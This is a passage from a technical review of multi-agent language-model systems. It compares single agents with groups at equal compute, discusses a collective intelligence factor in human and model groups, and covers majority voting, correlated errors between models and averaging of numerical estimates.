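The single agent had the highest average at every limit of 500 tokens or more, although its lead over the best group shrank to 0.3 points at 10,000. At 100 tokens, most groups did better than the single agent. This limit was too low for useful reasoning, and the groups sometimes exceeded it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the sequential group scored 65.4% against the single agent's 36.8%, but the service reported 281 thinking tokens for the group and 84 for the agent.

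At higher limits, too, the groups usually spent more. With the DeepSeek model on MuSiQue and a limit of 1,000, the single agent used 519 thinking tokens and scored 40.7%, while the debate used 998 and scored 31.5%. Equal spending is unlikely to have closed that gap. The main exception to the overall pattern was Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9% at a limit of 5,000. A single agent told to weigh several interpretations before answering scored 45.5%, which suggests that the ordinary prompt had left part of the budget unused.

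Tran and Kiela explain their result with an argument close to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof. A message that an agent writes from its context cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does, so an ideal reader of the full context would do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Because real models are not ideal readers, Tran and Kiela also looked for conditions in which a group would do better. They let Qwen write its reasoning on MuSiQue questions, then damaged that text before the model answered.

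When random tokens replaced 30% of the reasoning, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential group 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the single agent scored 20.0% and the group 22.5%. Deleting 70% of the reasoning left the single agent slightly ahead, as did adding irrelevant sentences. Dividing the work into steps may help when misleading text interferes with one line of reasoning. The experiment is weaker evidence about long documents because it damaged the model's own reasoning rather than a source it had to read.

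### Controls for roles, models and information

Even at equal computation, a group may differ from a single agent in several ways at once. Its members may have assigned roles, separate contexts, different underlying models or different facts. Researchers can isolate the effect of each feature by comparing the group with a control that lacks only that feature.

In linearization, one model plays every role in turn. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues had the strongest member of each team carry out every phase of the team's protocol, with roughly the team's total budget and access to its own earlier outputs. A team that beats this control benefits from having separate members, but the benefit may come from their interaction or from the use of different models. They therefore added a homogeneous team, in which three copies of the strongest member followed the same protocol. Comparing this team with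 the mixed team shows the effect of changing the models, because the roles and the pattern of messages are the same.

On mathematics and physics, the mixed team averaged 66.7%, linearization (one agent following the same script) 58.7%, and the homogeneous team (three copies of one model) 56.0%. On knowledge and logic, the mixed team averaged 72.8%, linearization 72.1%, and the homogeneous team 70.9%. In both cases, the homogeneous team did no better on average than the single agent. The large gain in mathematics and physics appeared only when different models took part. On knowledge and logic, the mixed team's lead over linearization was 0.7 points, which is too small to be strong evidence of an advantage.

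Xu and colleagues prove that one agent can sometimes reproduce a homogeneous group exactly. At each step, the agent must receive the same role instructions and visible text as the group member whose turn it is, and the model must draw its tokens in the same way. The proof also requires that tools return the same result for the same input and that the choice of the next role depends only on the visible record. Under these conditions, the single agent produces the same messages as the group, so using several agents doesn't change the answers.

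In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the single agent kept the whole conversation in its context, so it was no longer an exact match for the group: it could see text that a separate member would not have seen. They used GPT-4o mini to run protocols from two automatic design programs on six benchmarks. With protocols from their own program, OneFlow, the single agent equalled or slightly exceeded the separate agents on all six. With protocols from AFlow, it did worse on four, including a test whose questions draw on several documents, where it scored 68.4 and the separate agents scored 72.1. A homogeneous group can thus still benefit from keeping its members' contexts apart, and linearization is a way to measure that benefit.

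When the members hold different facts, the comparison needs a different control. He and colleagues gave all the facts to one agent with the same token budget as the group. If this agent does better than the group, dividing the facts hurt performance, and the group's messages did not fully make up for it. In their comparison, the agent scored 94.2%, close to the 95.9% of a group whose members forwarded their facts. A group that beats solo agents holding only a fraction of the facts has shared information successfully, but that result is no reason to divide the facts when one agent could have had them all.

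### Testing differences on the same questions

Some questions are much harder than others, and this variation can hide a real difference between a group and the system it is compared with. A paired test reduces the problem by comparing the two on each question. Tran and Kiela's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, show how much this helps. The single agent and the sequential group were both right on 265 questions and both wrong on 714. Only the single agent was right on 124, and only the group was right on 72.

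The two sides had the same result on 979 questions, so the difference in accuracy comes from the other 196. It is (124 − 72) / 1,175, or 4.4 percentage points. The paired calculation gives a standard error of about 1.2 points. Treating the two sets of results as if they came from unrelated questions would give about 1.9 points and make the evidence look weaker than it is.

Repeated runs can make a result look more certain than it is. Eight runs on each of 56 questions produce 448 results, but a question that is hard in one run will probably be hard in the others. If all eight runs on a question always agreed, the true standard error would be 2.8 times the one calculated by treating the 448 results as independent. He and colleagues avoid this error by clustering their tests by question, which treats all runs on a question as related. They test the levels of the ladder in order and credit a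 group with a level only if it passes that level and every one below it. They also check the procedure by grading independent agents as if they were a group, which should show no gain.

A paired test can still be inconclusive if it has too few questions. Hu and colleagues tried a rule that started a debate only when three sampled answers all differed. On 300 questions, the rule beat the best fixed protocol by 1.3 points for one model, but the 95% interval ran from −3.7 to +5.3, so the true effect could be a small benefit or a small loss.

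### When speed or context length is the limit

A group that does worse than a single agent at equal tokens could still be the better choice when time or context space matters more. A programmer who needs a repair quickly may be happy to pay for ten agents if they finish sooner than one. A single agent with a full context window cannot take in another document, even if it has tokens left in its budget.

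A comparison should match the resource that is scarce and let the alternatives to the group use it well too. Solo agents can also run in parallel, so a vote among ten takes about as long as the slowest of them, but a three-round debate must run its rounds one after another. Matching elapsed time instead of tokens may therefore make the comparison harder for a debate. Delegation fares better when time is matched, because members can do different parts of a job at the same time, whereas voters each repeat the whole job.

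To test the effect of limits on reading, He and colleagues built DocSweep, a set of 128 questions whose answers depend on facts scattered across many documents. Each agent could take only 12 actions, too few to open all the relevant documents. In one group, three readers divided the documents and a fourth member combined their findings. This group answered 93.0% of the questions correctly, compared with about 17% for pass@*n* at the same token budget. Dividing the reading still helped at equal tokens because each additional solo agent had the same action limit and could not read enough.

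The size of that advantage depends on the limit, which He and colleagues chose. They also selected questions that a solo agent under the limit usually failed but that a reader who opened every relevant document could answer. Another control would give one agent the group's total number of actions and let it read in stages, taking notes as its context filled up. A developer who can raise the limit for a single agent would need that comparison before concluding that the task requires a group.

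## A general factor of collective intelligence

A comparison at equal computation can show that a group does well on one test. Psychologists who study human groups have also asked whether a group that does well on one kind of task tends to do well on others. If so, a short set of tasks could predict how the group will handle new work. They call this general ability the collective intelligence factor and have disagreed since 2010 about whether human groups have it. In 2026, researchers reported finding it in groups of language models.

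### How factor analysis works

The method comes from intelligence tests for individuals. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that people who score high on one mental test tend to score high on others. Factor analysis condenses this pattern into a few numbers. To apply it to groups, a researcher gives many groups the same tasks and calculates the correlation between the scores on each pair of tasks. A correlation of 0 means the two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

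The analysis then finds the first factor, which is the weighted sum of task scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between groups. A second factor captures as much as possible of what remains. A task's loading is its correlation with a factor. When the first factor captures much more of the differences than the second and most tasks load on it, researchers call it a general factor.

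The size of the first factor depends on the correlations and the number of tasks. If every pair among *k* tasks has the same correlation *r*, the first factor's share of the variance (the usual measure of how much scores differ) is

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

If five tasks are unrelated, the first factor still explains 20% of the variance, so a share of that size would not indicate a general ability. The share rises to 42% when the average correlation between tasks is 0.28, and to 64% when it is 0.55.

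Factor analysis does not identify the cause of the correlations. Some groups may score higher on every task because they coordinate better, have more able members, or try harder, and any of these would produce a general factor.

### The factor in human groups

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave 40 groups of three people five tasks: brainstorming, solving visual puzzles, making moral judgments, planning a shopping trip and typing together. The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.12 to 0.50, with an average of 0.28. The first factor explained 43% of the variance and the second 18%. Each group then played checkers against a computer. A group's factor score correlated with its checkers result at 0.52. Its members' average intelligence correlated with that result at only 0.18, which could easily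 be chance in a sample of 40.

In a second study of 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor explained 44% of the variance in scores and the second explained 20%, similar to the first study. The final task was an architectural design problem. Among 63 people who did it alone, intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33. Among groups, the factor score significantly predicted performance, but members' average intelligence did not. The first factor's shares of 43% in the first study and 44% in the second include variance specific to single tasks. When Woolley and colleagues estimated only the variance that tasks shared, the first factor explained 31% and 35%, respectively.

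Across both studies, the factor correlated weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of its most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated more strongly (0.26) with the members' average social sensitivity, measured by how well they could read emotions from pictures of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (−0.41). Groups with more women scored higher (0.23), largely because women did better on the eyes test. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* warns that many people score near the maximum on this test, which makes it a poor measure of differences between them.

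*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found one general factor. How a group collaborated predicted its factor score best, followed by members' individual skill and then group composition. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports that the average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and that the factor explained 44% of the variance. It also points out that all 22 studies came from the same research team and used that team's own set of online tasks.

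### Two objections from 2017

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and objected that the factor explains little of the variance in many of the tasks. In the first study by Woolley and colleagues, for example, the factor explained 53% of the variance in the visual puzzles but 10% in brainstorming. These percentages are the squares of the tasks' loadings, 0.73 and 0.32, which Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) collected from that study in *g versus c*.

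Crede and Howardson also argued that even the modest correlations might be inflated, for two reasons. A few groups that hardly tried would score low on everything, which would make the tasks look related. The same people take part in all of a group's tasks, so their individual abilities affect every score. In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that the critics had misinterpreted the evidence on how strongly the factor relates to the tasks, and that the data did not support either source of inflation. They agreed that the measures needed improvement.

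Bates and Gupta (2017) accepted that there was a general factor but attributed it to the intelligence of the group's members. They ran three studies with 26, 40 and 40 groups. Rowe, Hattie and Hester report that average member IQ accounted for over 80% of the variation in group scores. Riedl and colleagues found that collaboration predicts the factor better than individual skill does, which counts against this explanation, but the two teams used different tasks. Several of Bates and Gupta's tasks, such as filling in missing letters, closely resemble items in an ordinary intelligence test.

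In the 19 samples that Rowe, Hattie and Hester reviewed, Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor every time they tried, but every independent attempt failed at least in part. In one of the independent studies, 86 groups did four tasks, and three of the six correlations between the tasks were negative. Barlow concluded from that study, in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, that group performance depends mostly on the task and on how members communicate. Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted better than one, though 29 groups are very few for such an analysis.

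In the 2021 review, the factor had an average correlation of 0.26 with performance on a later task, across 857 groups. Average member IQ had a correlation of only 0.06, across 366 groups, but three earlier reviews of research on teams had put it at about 0.28. The low figure is open to doubt, partly because most studies gave individuals one kind of test and groups another. A weak correlation between the two may reflect the difference between the tests as well as any difference between individual and collective ability. Experiments with language models can avoid this problem because a researcher can give a model and a group the same tasks.

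### 108 groups of language models

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, looked for a general factor of collective intelligence in 108 groups built from eight models. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 32 and 72 billion parameters), GLM-4-9B, InternLM2.5-20B and Gemma 2 27B. Each group had three, five or eight members, which were either copies of one model or a mix of different models.

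The agents debated, each reading only the answers of the agents it was linked to, and a majority vote decided the group's answer. For code and writing, where answers rarely match word for word, the group returned the answer most similar to the others.

Each group's links formed one of three kinds of network. In a fully connected network, every agent read every other agent's answers. In a star, one central agent exchanged answers with all the others, which were not linked to each other. In a random network, chance determined at least some of the links. Zhou and colleagues ran each of 54 designs twice, once with two rounds and once with three, for a total of 108 groups. The two versions of a design usually scored within a few points of each other, so the sample contains less independent evidence than 108 separate designs would.

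The five tasks were multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, competition mathematics, finding a legal chess move, writing short programs, and writing sentences that had to include 20 to 30 given concepts. The average correlation between tasks was 0.55, about twice the human figure. Mathematics, programming and the multiple-choice questions correlated at about 0.85 with one another, while chess and writing were almost unrelated (0.09).

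The first factor explained 66.3% of the variance and the second 18.7%. A single factor did not reproduce the correlations exactly, and the mismatch was too large to be chance (*p* < 0.001). In the first human study, the mismatch was well within chance (*p* = 0.89), although with 40 groups the study could detect only a large one. One dominant factor therefore describes the language-model groups fairly well, but it misses some real structure in the correlations.

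To give each group a score, Zhou and colleagues first standardised the results on each task, so that a value of 0 means average and 1 means one standard deviation above average. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the standardised result of group *j* on task *i*, and *w*(*i*) is the task's loading, then

raw score of *j* = [ sum over *i* of *w*(*i*) × *s*(*i*, *j*) ] / [ sum over *i* of *w*(*i*) ]

They then rescaled the raw scores in the manner of an IQ test:

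factor score of *j* = 100 + 15 × (raw score of *j* − mean raw score) / standard deviation of raw scores

A group one standard deviation above the mean therefore scores 115. The score measures a group's position among these 108 groups, so adding 50 weak groups to the sample would raise every strong group's score.

The factor also predicted results on tasks left out of its calculation. Zhou and colleagues calculated it from four of the five tasks and correlated it with groups' results on the fifth, repeating this for each task. The correlation was above 0.8 for three tasks and around 0.5 for the other two. The correlations between tasks suggest that those two were chess and writing. A developer could use results on some tasks to guess which groups will do well on another, most reliably when the tasks are similar.

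### Skill congruence and the central agent

Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict the factor score from the design of the group. They first gave each model an individual ability score, calculated by the same method from its solo results. The best predictor was skill congruence, a measure from research on people. A group has high skill congruence when its more able members do more of the work. They measured it as the correlation between the members' ability scores and their numbers of links.

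One five-member star contained models with ability scores of 116.3, 95.2, 94.5, 92.1 and 80.5. The central agent has four links and the others have one each. Skill congruence is 0.89 with the strongest model at the centre and −0.66 with the weakest. Because the outer agents in a star all have the same number of links, skill congruence depends only on how far the central agent's ability is above or below the group's average, relative to how much the members' abilities vary.

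In a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees, skill congruence accounted for more than half of the total predictor importance and average member ability for 37%. The ability of the strongest member, group size, and the amount of communication each accounted for less than 5%. These shares measure how much each predictor improved the forest's predictions of group scores in this sample, not how much a group would gain if a developer changed its network.

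A more direct test kept the members the same and changed only the central agent. Zhou and colleagues took three sets of five different models and arranged each set as a star five times, with each model at the centre once, and also as a fully connected network. The table shows the factor scores after two rounds, next to those of five fully connected copies of each set's strongest model.

| Models in the set | Fully connected | Best of five stars | Five copies of the strongest model |
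|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, InternLM, Qwen 7B, Gemma, Qwen 32B | 97.5 | 108.4 | 113.6 |
| GLM, Qwen 7B, Gemma, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 32B | 107.8 | 110.9 | 113.6 |
| GPT-3.5, Gemma, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 32B, Qwen 72B | 115.5 | 117.7 | 120.1 |

In the first set, the star network scored highest with Qwen 32B, the strongest model, at the centre. The other four stars scored between 86.7 and 97.5. The best star beat the fully connected network in every set and needed fewer messages. Its lead was large only in the first set, where one model was far stronger than the rest. Picking the best of five stars after seeing the results also inflates its lead slightly.

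Copies of the strongest model did even better in all three sets. A star network with a strong central agent may work mainly by spreading that agent's answers. Each outer agent reads only the central agent's answer before revising its own, and if most of them adopt that answer, it wins the vote. Skill congruence would then measure how well a group follows its best member, which can be useful but doesn't require the group to produce new ideas.

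Zhou and colleagues use two groups to argue that stronger models don't guarantee a better group. The first, the star with Qwen 32B at the centre, scored 108.4 and cost 3.13 yuan to run on the five tasks. The second had Qwen 72B in place of InternLM, which raised its members' average ability from 95.7 to 101.3, but it scored only 98.8 and cost 5.49 yuan. It also had a random network instead of a star, so the comparison shows that a poor arrangement can outweigh a better member, but not how much each change contributed. The five copies of Qwen 32B, which scored 113.6, would be a useful third group to compare.

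The importance of skill congruence is hard to interpret for another reason. A correlation is undefined when one of its two variables is the same for every member. All members of a fully connected network have the same number of links, so skill congruence is undefined for all 38 fully connected groups. In 32 of these, the members also have the same ability because they are copies of one model. Zhou and colleagues do not say what value they used for the 38 groups.

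The choice could matter a great deal. If all 38 fully connected groups were given the same number, such as zero, the random forest could have used it to identify them, and most were groups of copies. The 20 lowest scores in the sample all belong to copies of the five weaker models. Some of the importance credited to skill congruence may therefore come from recognising these groups. Repeating the analysis on only the 70 stars and random networks would show how much.

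The network still affected scores where this problem does not arise. Ten of the random networks connected the same eight models, one copy of each, and their scores after two rounds ranged from 90.1 to 108.0. Zhou and colleagues also added the predicted factor score to the goals of two programs that design networks automatically. With the same eight models, this improved results by 1.1% to 12.3% on tasks left out of training. Arranging the same members well can help on several tasks, but neither result is a comparison with the group's strongest member working alone.

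### Member ability as a source of the factor

A general factor would appear in these groups even if their members never communicated. Suppose that each group returns the answer of one member picked at random. Groups of strong models would outscore groups of weak models on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so scores on the three would be correlated and factor analysis would find a general factor. This assumes that some models are better than others at most things, which is realistic. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence of a general factor among single models and rely on it when they give each model one ability score.

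A simple model shows how large such a factor could be. Let a group's score on each task be the sum of its members' average ability, which is the same for all tasks, and other influences, which are separate for each task. If ability has variance *V* across groups and the other influences have variance *U*, the correlation between any two tasks is

*r* = *V* / (*V* + *U*)

The correlation rises when the groups differ widely in ability. If *V* is twice *U*, it is 0.67. If the same individuals instead form random groups of five, strong and weak members partly cancel out, and the variance of average ability falls to a fifth. If *U* stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.4 / 1.4, or 0.29. These values are only an illustration, but they show why the higher figures for language models need not mean that their groups have more general ability than groups of people. Woolley and colleagues assigned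 people to groups at random, whereas 32 of the 108 language-model groups consisted entirely of copies of a single model, which preserves the full difference between a strong model and a weak one.

The scores of individual groups suggest that a group's performance depends largely on its members' ability. Sixteen groups each consisted of three fully connected copies of one model, so their size and network were the same. After two rounds, their scores ranged from 52.9 for GLM to 116.8 for Qwen 72B, a difference of more than four standard deviations. Rearranging the network among the same eight models changed the score by at most 18 points. The two highest scores in the sample, 120.8 and 120.1, came from groups of five copies of Qwen 72B, the strongest single model. The best mixed group scored 117.7.

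A high factor score also doesn't show that a group beats its average member or its best one. Standardising the results removes any gain or loss that all groups share. If communication had lowered every group's score by ten points on every test, the factor scores would not change. The ability scores of single models can't serve as the baseline, because they are on a separate scale on which the eight models average 100. Subtracting Qwen 32B's ability score of 116.3 from its star group's factor score of 108.4 therefore doesn't give a gain or a loss.

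The age of the eight models also limits the study, since all date from 2024 or earlier. Zhou and colleagues chose tasks on which these models scored between 40% and 81% on average. Current models answer nearly all such mathematics and programming questions correctly, which leaves few differences in their scores to correlate. A new study would need harder tasks and might find a larger or smaller factor.

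### Designs that could separate the two

To find a factor that comes from interaction, researchers first have to account for what the members can do without it. They could run every member alone on the same five kinds of task and use the answers to predict each group's score. For groups of language models, a good prediction is the score of a majority vote among the same members without communication, with enough extra samples to match the group's token budget. Subtracting this prediction from the group's score on each task leaves the gain or loss from interaction, which Fan and colleagues call collaboration gain. Factor analysis of these differences would show whether groups that gain from interaction on one task also gain on others.

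The vote matters as a baseline because voting alone can raise scores a lot. Rowe, Hattie and Hester describe an experiment in which people who took an IQ test alone averaged 122. When researchers took the most common answers among 12 such people, who had not communicated, the result was equivalent to an IQ of 145. Voting could also explain why, in the study by Zhou and colleagues, seven of the eight models had higher two-round scores with five copies than with three.

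The solo and group runs should use different questions of the same kind, so that a lucky or unlucky set of questions does not affect both scores. In one study reviewed by Rowe, Hattie and Hester, for example, 550 school students solved half of a set of visual puzzles alone and the other half in groups of five. The students' individual chances of success were strongly related to the groups' choices.

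Researchers would also need to combine every set of members with every network, including one without any links. They could then estimate how much of the variation comes from the members, the network, and particular combinations of the two. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind, with eight language models under different forms of organisation on 25 tasks that require long collaboration. Both the model and the organisation affected performance, and better organisation helped the models to a broadly similar degree. Medium-sized models did better than large ones, so a model's size was a poor guide to how well its groups would work. All 25 tasks came from one simulated environment, which makes them less suitable for finding an ability that extends to mathematics or writing.

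Zhou and colleagues predicted factor scores from group designs, explaining over 80% of the variance in held-out groups. But each design appears in the sample twice, once with two rounds and once with three. Unless both versions were always on the same side of the split, the prediction model could have been trained on a near-copy of the group it was predicting. A stricter test would hold out whole sets of models along with all their networks, and check whether the factor still predicts which groups will do better than their members' votes.

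## Voting and averaging without communication

Combining the answers of agents that never communicate can improve on a single agent, because some of their mistakes cancel out. In the mathematics experiment by Du and colleagues, a plain vote improved on a single agent by half as much as debate did. The gain from combining answers depends on how accurate the agents are and how often they make the same mistakes.

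### Condorcet's jury theorem

The basic result on voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two options, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is above 1/2, and the voters' chances of being right are independent of one another. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. For *n* voters, that chance is

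*P* = sum over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n* of [ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) ]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. Take five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time. Exactly three are right 30.9% of the time, exactly four 36.0% and all five 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

| Independent agents | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 55% | Each right 40% |
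|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 57.5% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 59.3% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 62.1% | 26.7% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 69.4% | 15.4% |

Agents that are barely better than chance gain slowly from adding voters. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a bound on the vote's error, which implies that the number of voters needed for a given reliability grows with 1/(*p* − 1/2)², where *p* is the probability that each agent is right. Agents that are right 55% of the time would need about 16 times as many voters as agents that are right 70% of the time. When agents are usually wrong, adding voters makes the vote less accurate.

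Under plurality voting, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes if the agents that are wrong split among several answers. If they all choose the same wrong answer, the right answer needs more than half.

The theorem also assumes that all voters are equally accurate. If one agent is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, their majority is right only 79.2% of the time, even with independent errors, which is worse than the best agent alone. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a simple majority is the best rule for equally accurate independent agents, and that votes should be weighted differently when accuracy differs. With two options, the right weight for an agent with accuracy *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). An agent at 90% then outweighs five agents at 60%, but not six.

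### Correlated errors and the effective number of voters

Agents can fail to be independent even if they never communicate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains, voters who don't influence one another may still share causes of error, such as the same misleading evidence. For language models, these causes include training text and the wording of the question.

As a simple model of this, suppose that the five agents at 70% answer independently half the time, and the other half they all give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. The majority is right 83.7% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, so its overall accuracy is 76.8%, and correlation has halved the gain from voting. Adding agents can't raise the accuracy above 85%, because even a very large group would be right only 70% of the time when all its members give the same answer.

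Let *r* be the average correlation between one agent's being right and another's, which in this example is 0.5. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of agents that are right:

variance = [ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ] × [ 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r* ]

For independent agents, the second bracket equals 1. Dividing *n* by this bracket therefore gives the number of independent agents whose share would vary equally, known as the effective number of voters:

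effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The five agents count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.67 voters. As *n* grows, the effective number rises toward a limit of 1/*r*, so here no group would count as more than two voters.

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies but doesn't determine the vote's accuracy. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses a different model of correlation, in which all agents fail together on some questions and err independently on the rest. If they all fail on 17.6% of questions and are each right 85% of the time on the others, their individual accuracy is again 70% and their correlation 0.5. Yet five such agents reach 80.2% by majority vote, compared with 76.8% for five agents that sometimes repeat one draw. In very large groups the order reverses, and the agents that fail together reach 82.4% while those that sometimes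 repeat one draw reach 85%. Researchers who want to know how much a group could gain should therefore also count the questions that every member gets wrong, as Chen does, because those questions determine the any-member score.

### Why copies add less than their number suggests

Copies of one model are correlated even when the program draws every answer separately, because the same questions are hard for all of them. In the earlier example, each copy had a 0.9 chance of being right on the easy half of a test and a 0.1 chance on the hard half. If one copy gets a question wrong, the question is much more likely to be a hard one, so the next copy is much more likely to be wrong too. The correlation is 0.64, and five copies count as 1.4 independent voters.

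Sampling a model more times shows more precisely which answer it tends to give, but once that answer is clear, further votes change little. In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), models judged lists of recommendations, and accuracy rose sharply from one vote to about six and then levelled off.

Copies can also behave alike when they have a huge range of choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes 30 agents that ran the same model and came online together to build a computer game. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate line of work on the code, and 18 of the 30 chose "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 would have had the same branch name at least 35% of the time. In a writing workshop that gave no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs titled their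 first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

More than half of the agents that had to create "something impressive" built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that could translate its own source code, even though the agents could talk to one another. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Anthropic's explanation is that agents can differ only in their model, their context and the software around them. When all three are the same, many agents are likely to make the same bad decision.

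These observations show why agreement among copies is weak evidence, although they don't measure correlated errors, because a branch name isn't right or wrong. If the 30 agents had voted on a name, 18 votes would have looked like broad support, even though most of it came from a single tendency of the model. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and often different models.

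### How often different models make the same mistakes

Different models share some of these tendencies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also did so, even after the analysis controlled for shared developers. As models improve, combining them may therefore correct fewer of their remaining mistakes.

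Agreement on wrong answers can be higher for specialised questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors, but differences in ability may also have contributed, as they did in the example with one strong and two weak agents.

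In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) directly calculated the effective number of independent voters in a group of models. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the most common answer among 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6.

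The vote scored 72.0%, compared with 67.5% for the average model and 71.8% for the best. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the vote scored about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. On two similar tests, the vote scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best model. Changing the temperature or the wording of the prompt barely changed the correlation, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

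Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same label. Ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters across the three tests, though Kohli estimated this by drawing from the pooled labels and could not follow individual people.

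The correlation is even stronger in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). The paper cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, from research published in 2014.

Chen selected six models with similar accuracy, between 74% and 86.5%, to separate the effect of diversity from that of ability. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated samples from the best model. The table applies the effective-number formula to these measurements.

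| Voters | Correlation | Effective number | Limit for any group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| Three forecasting models (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.3 |
| Three models of similar accuracy (Chen) | 0.42 | 1.63 | 2.4 |
| Three samples of one model (Chen) | 0.80 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

Three answers from different models beat three repeated samples by 2.7 percentage points on average. The lead ranged from 1 to 5 points across the 60 ways Chen split the data. On a set of mathematics problems, where the different models' errors were more alike, the lead was 2 points and could have been due to chance. Diversity therefore seems to help a little when the models are about equally good.

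*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) found that a majority vote seldom beat the group's strongest member. The study tested all 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 models and counted a vote as right if at least two members were right. The vote beat the strongest member in only 9.95% of groups on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions, and 0.61% on MuSiQue. In every group, another member correctly answered some question that the strongest member missed, but this seldom helped the vote, because both of the other members had to be right.

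The same study casts doubt on choosing models by a diversity score. One such score counts how often at least one of two models is wrong. On all three tests, it had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 with the models' average error rate, so a developer who selected groups by this score would mostly be selecting weak models.

### Averaging numerical estimates

For numerical questions, a group can average its members' guesses. The diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page explains in *Making the Difference* (2007), relates the error of the average to the errors of the guesses. Let *s*(*i*) be the guess of member *i*, *c* the average guess and *t* the truth. Then

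(*c* − *t*)² = average of (*s*(*i*) − *t*)² − average of (*s*(*i*) − *c*)²

The left side is the group's squared error. The first term on the right is the members' average squared error, and the second is the diversity of their guesses, meaning their variance.

Suppose the truth is 100 and three agents guess 80, 110 and 125. Their average is 105, so the group's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The guesses differ from 105 by 25, 5 and 20, and the squares of these differences average 350. The theorem holds, since 25 = 375 − 350.

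Because diversity can't be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error, but it can be larger than the best member's. In the example, the group beats its best member, whose squared error was 100. If the guesses had been 100, 110 and 125, the group would have done worse than the agent that was exactly right.

Page concludes that diversity matters as much as ability. But adding diversity doesn't necessarily reduce the group's error, because changing a guess usually changes both terms of the equation. For example, changing the guess of 110 to 170 raises diversity from 350 to 1,350, but it also raises the average individual error from 375 to 1,975, so the group's squared error rises from 25 to 625. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) points out that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the theorem. A low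 average individual error guarantees a low group error, but high diversity does not.

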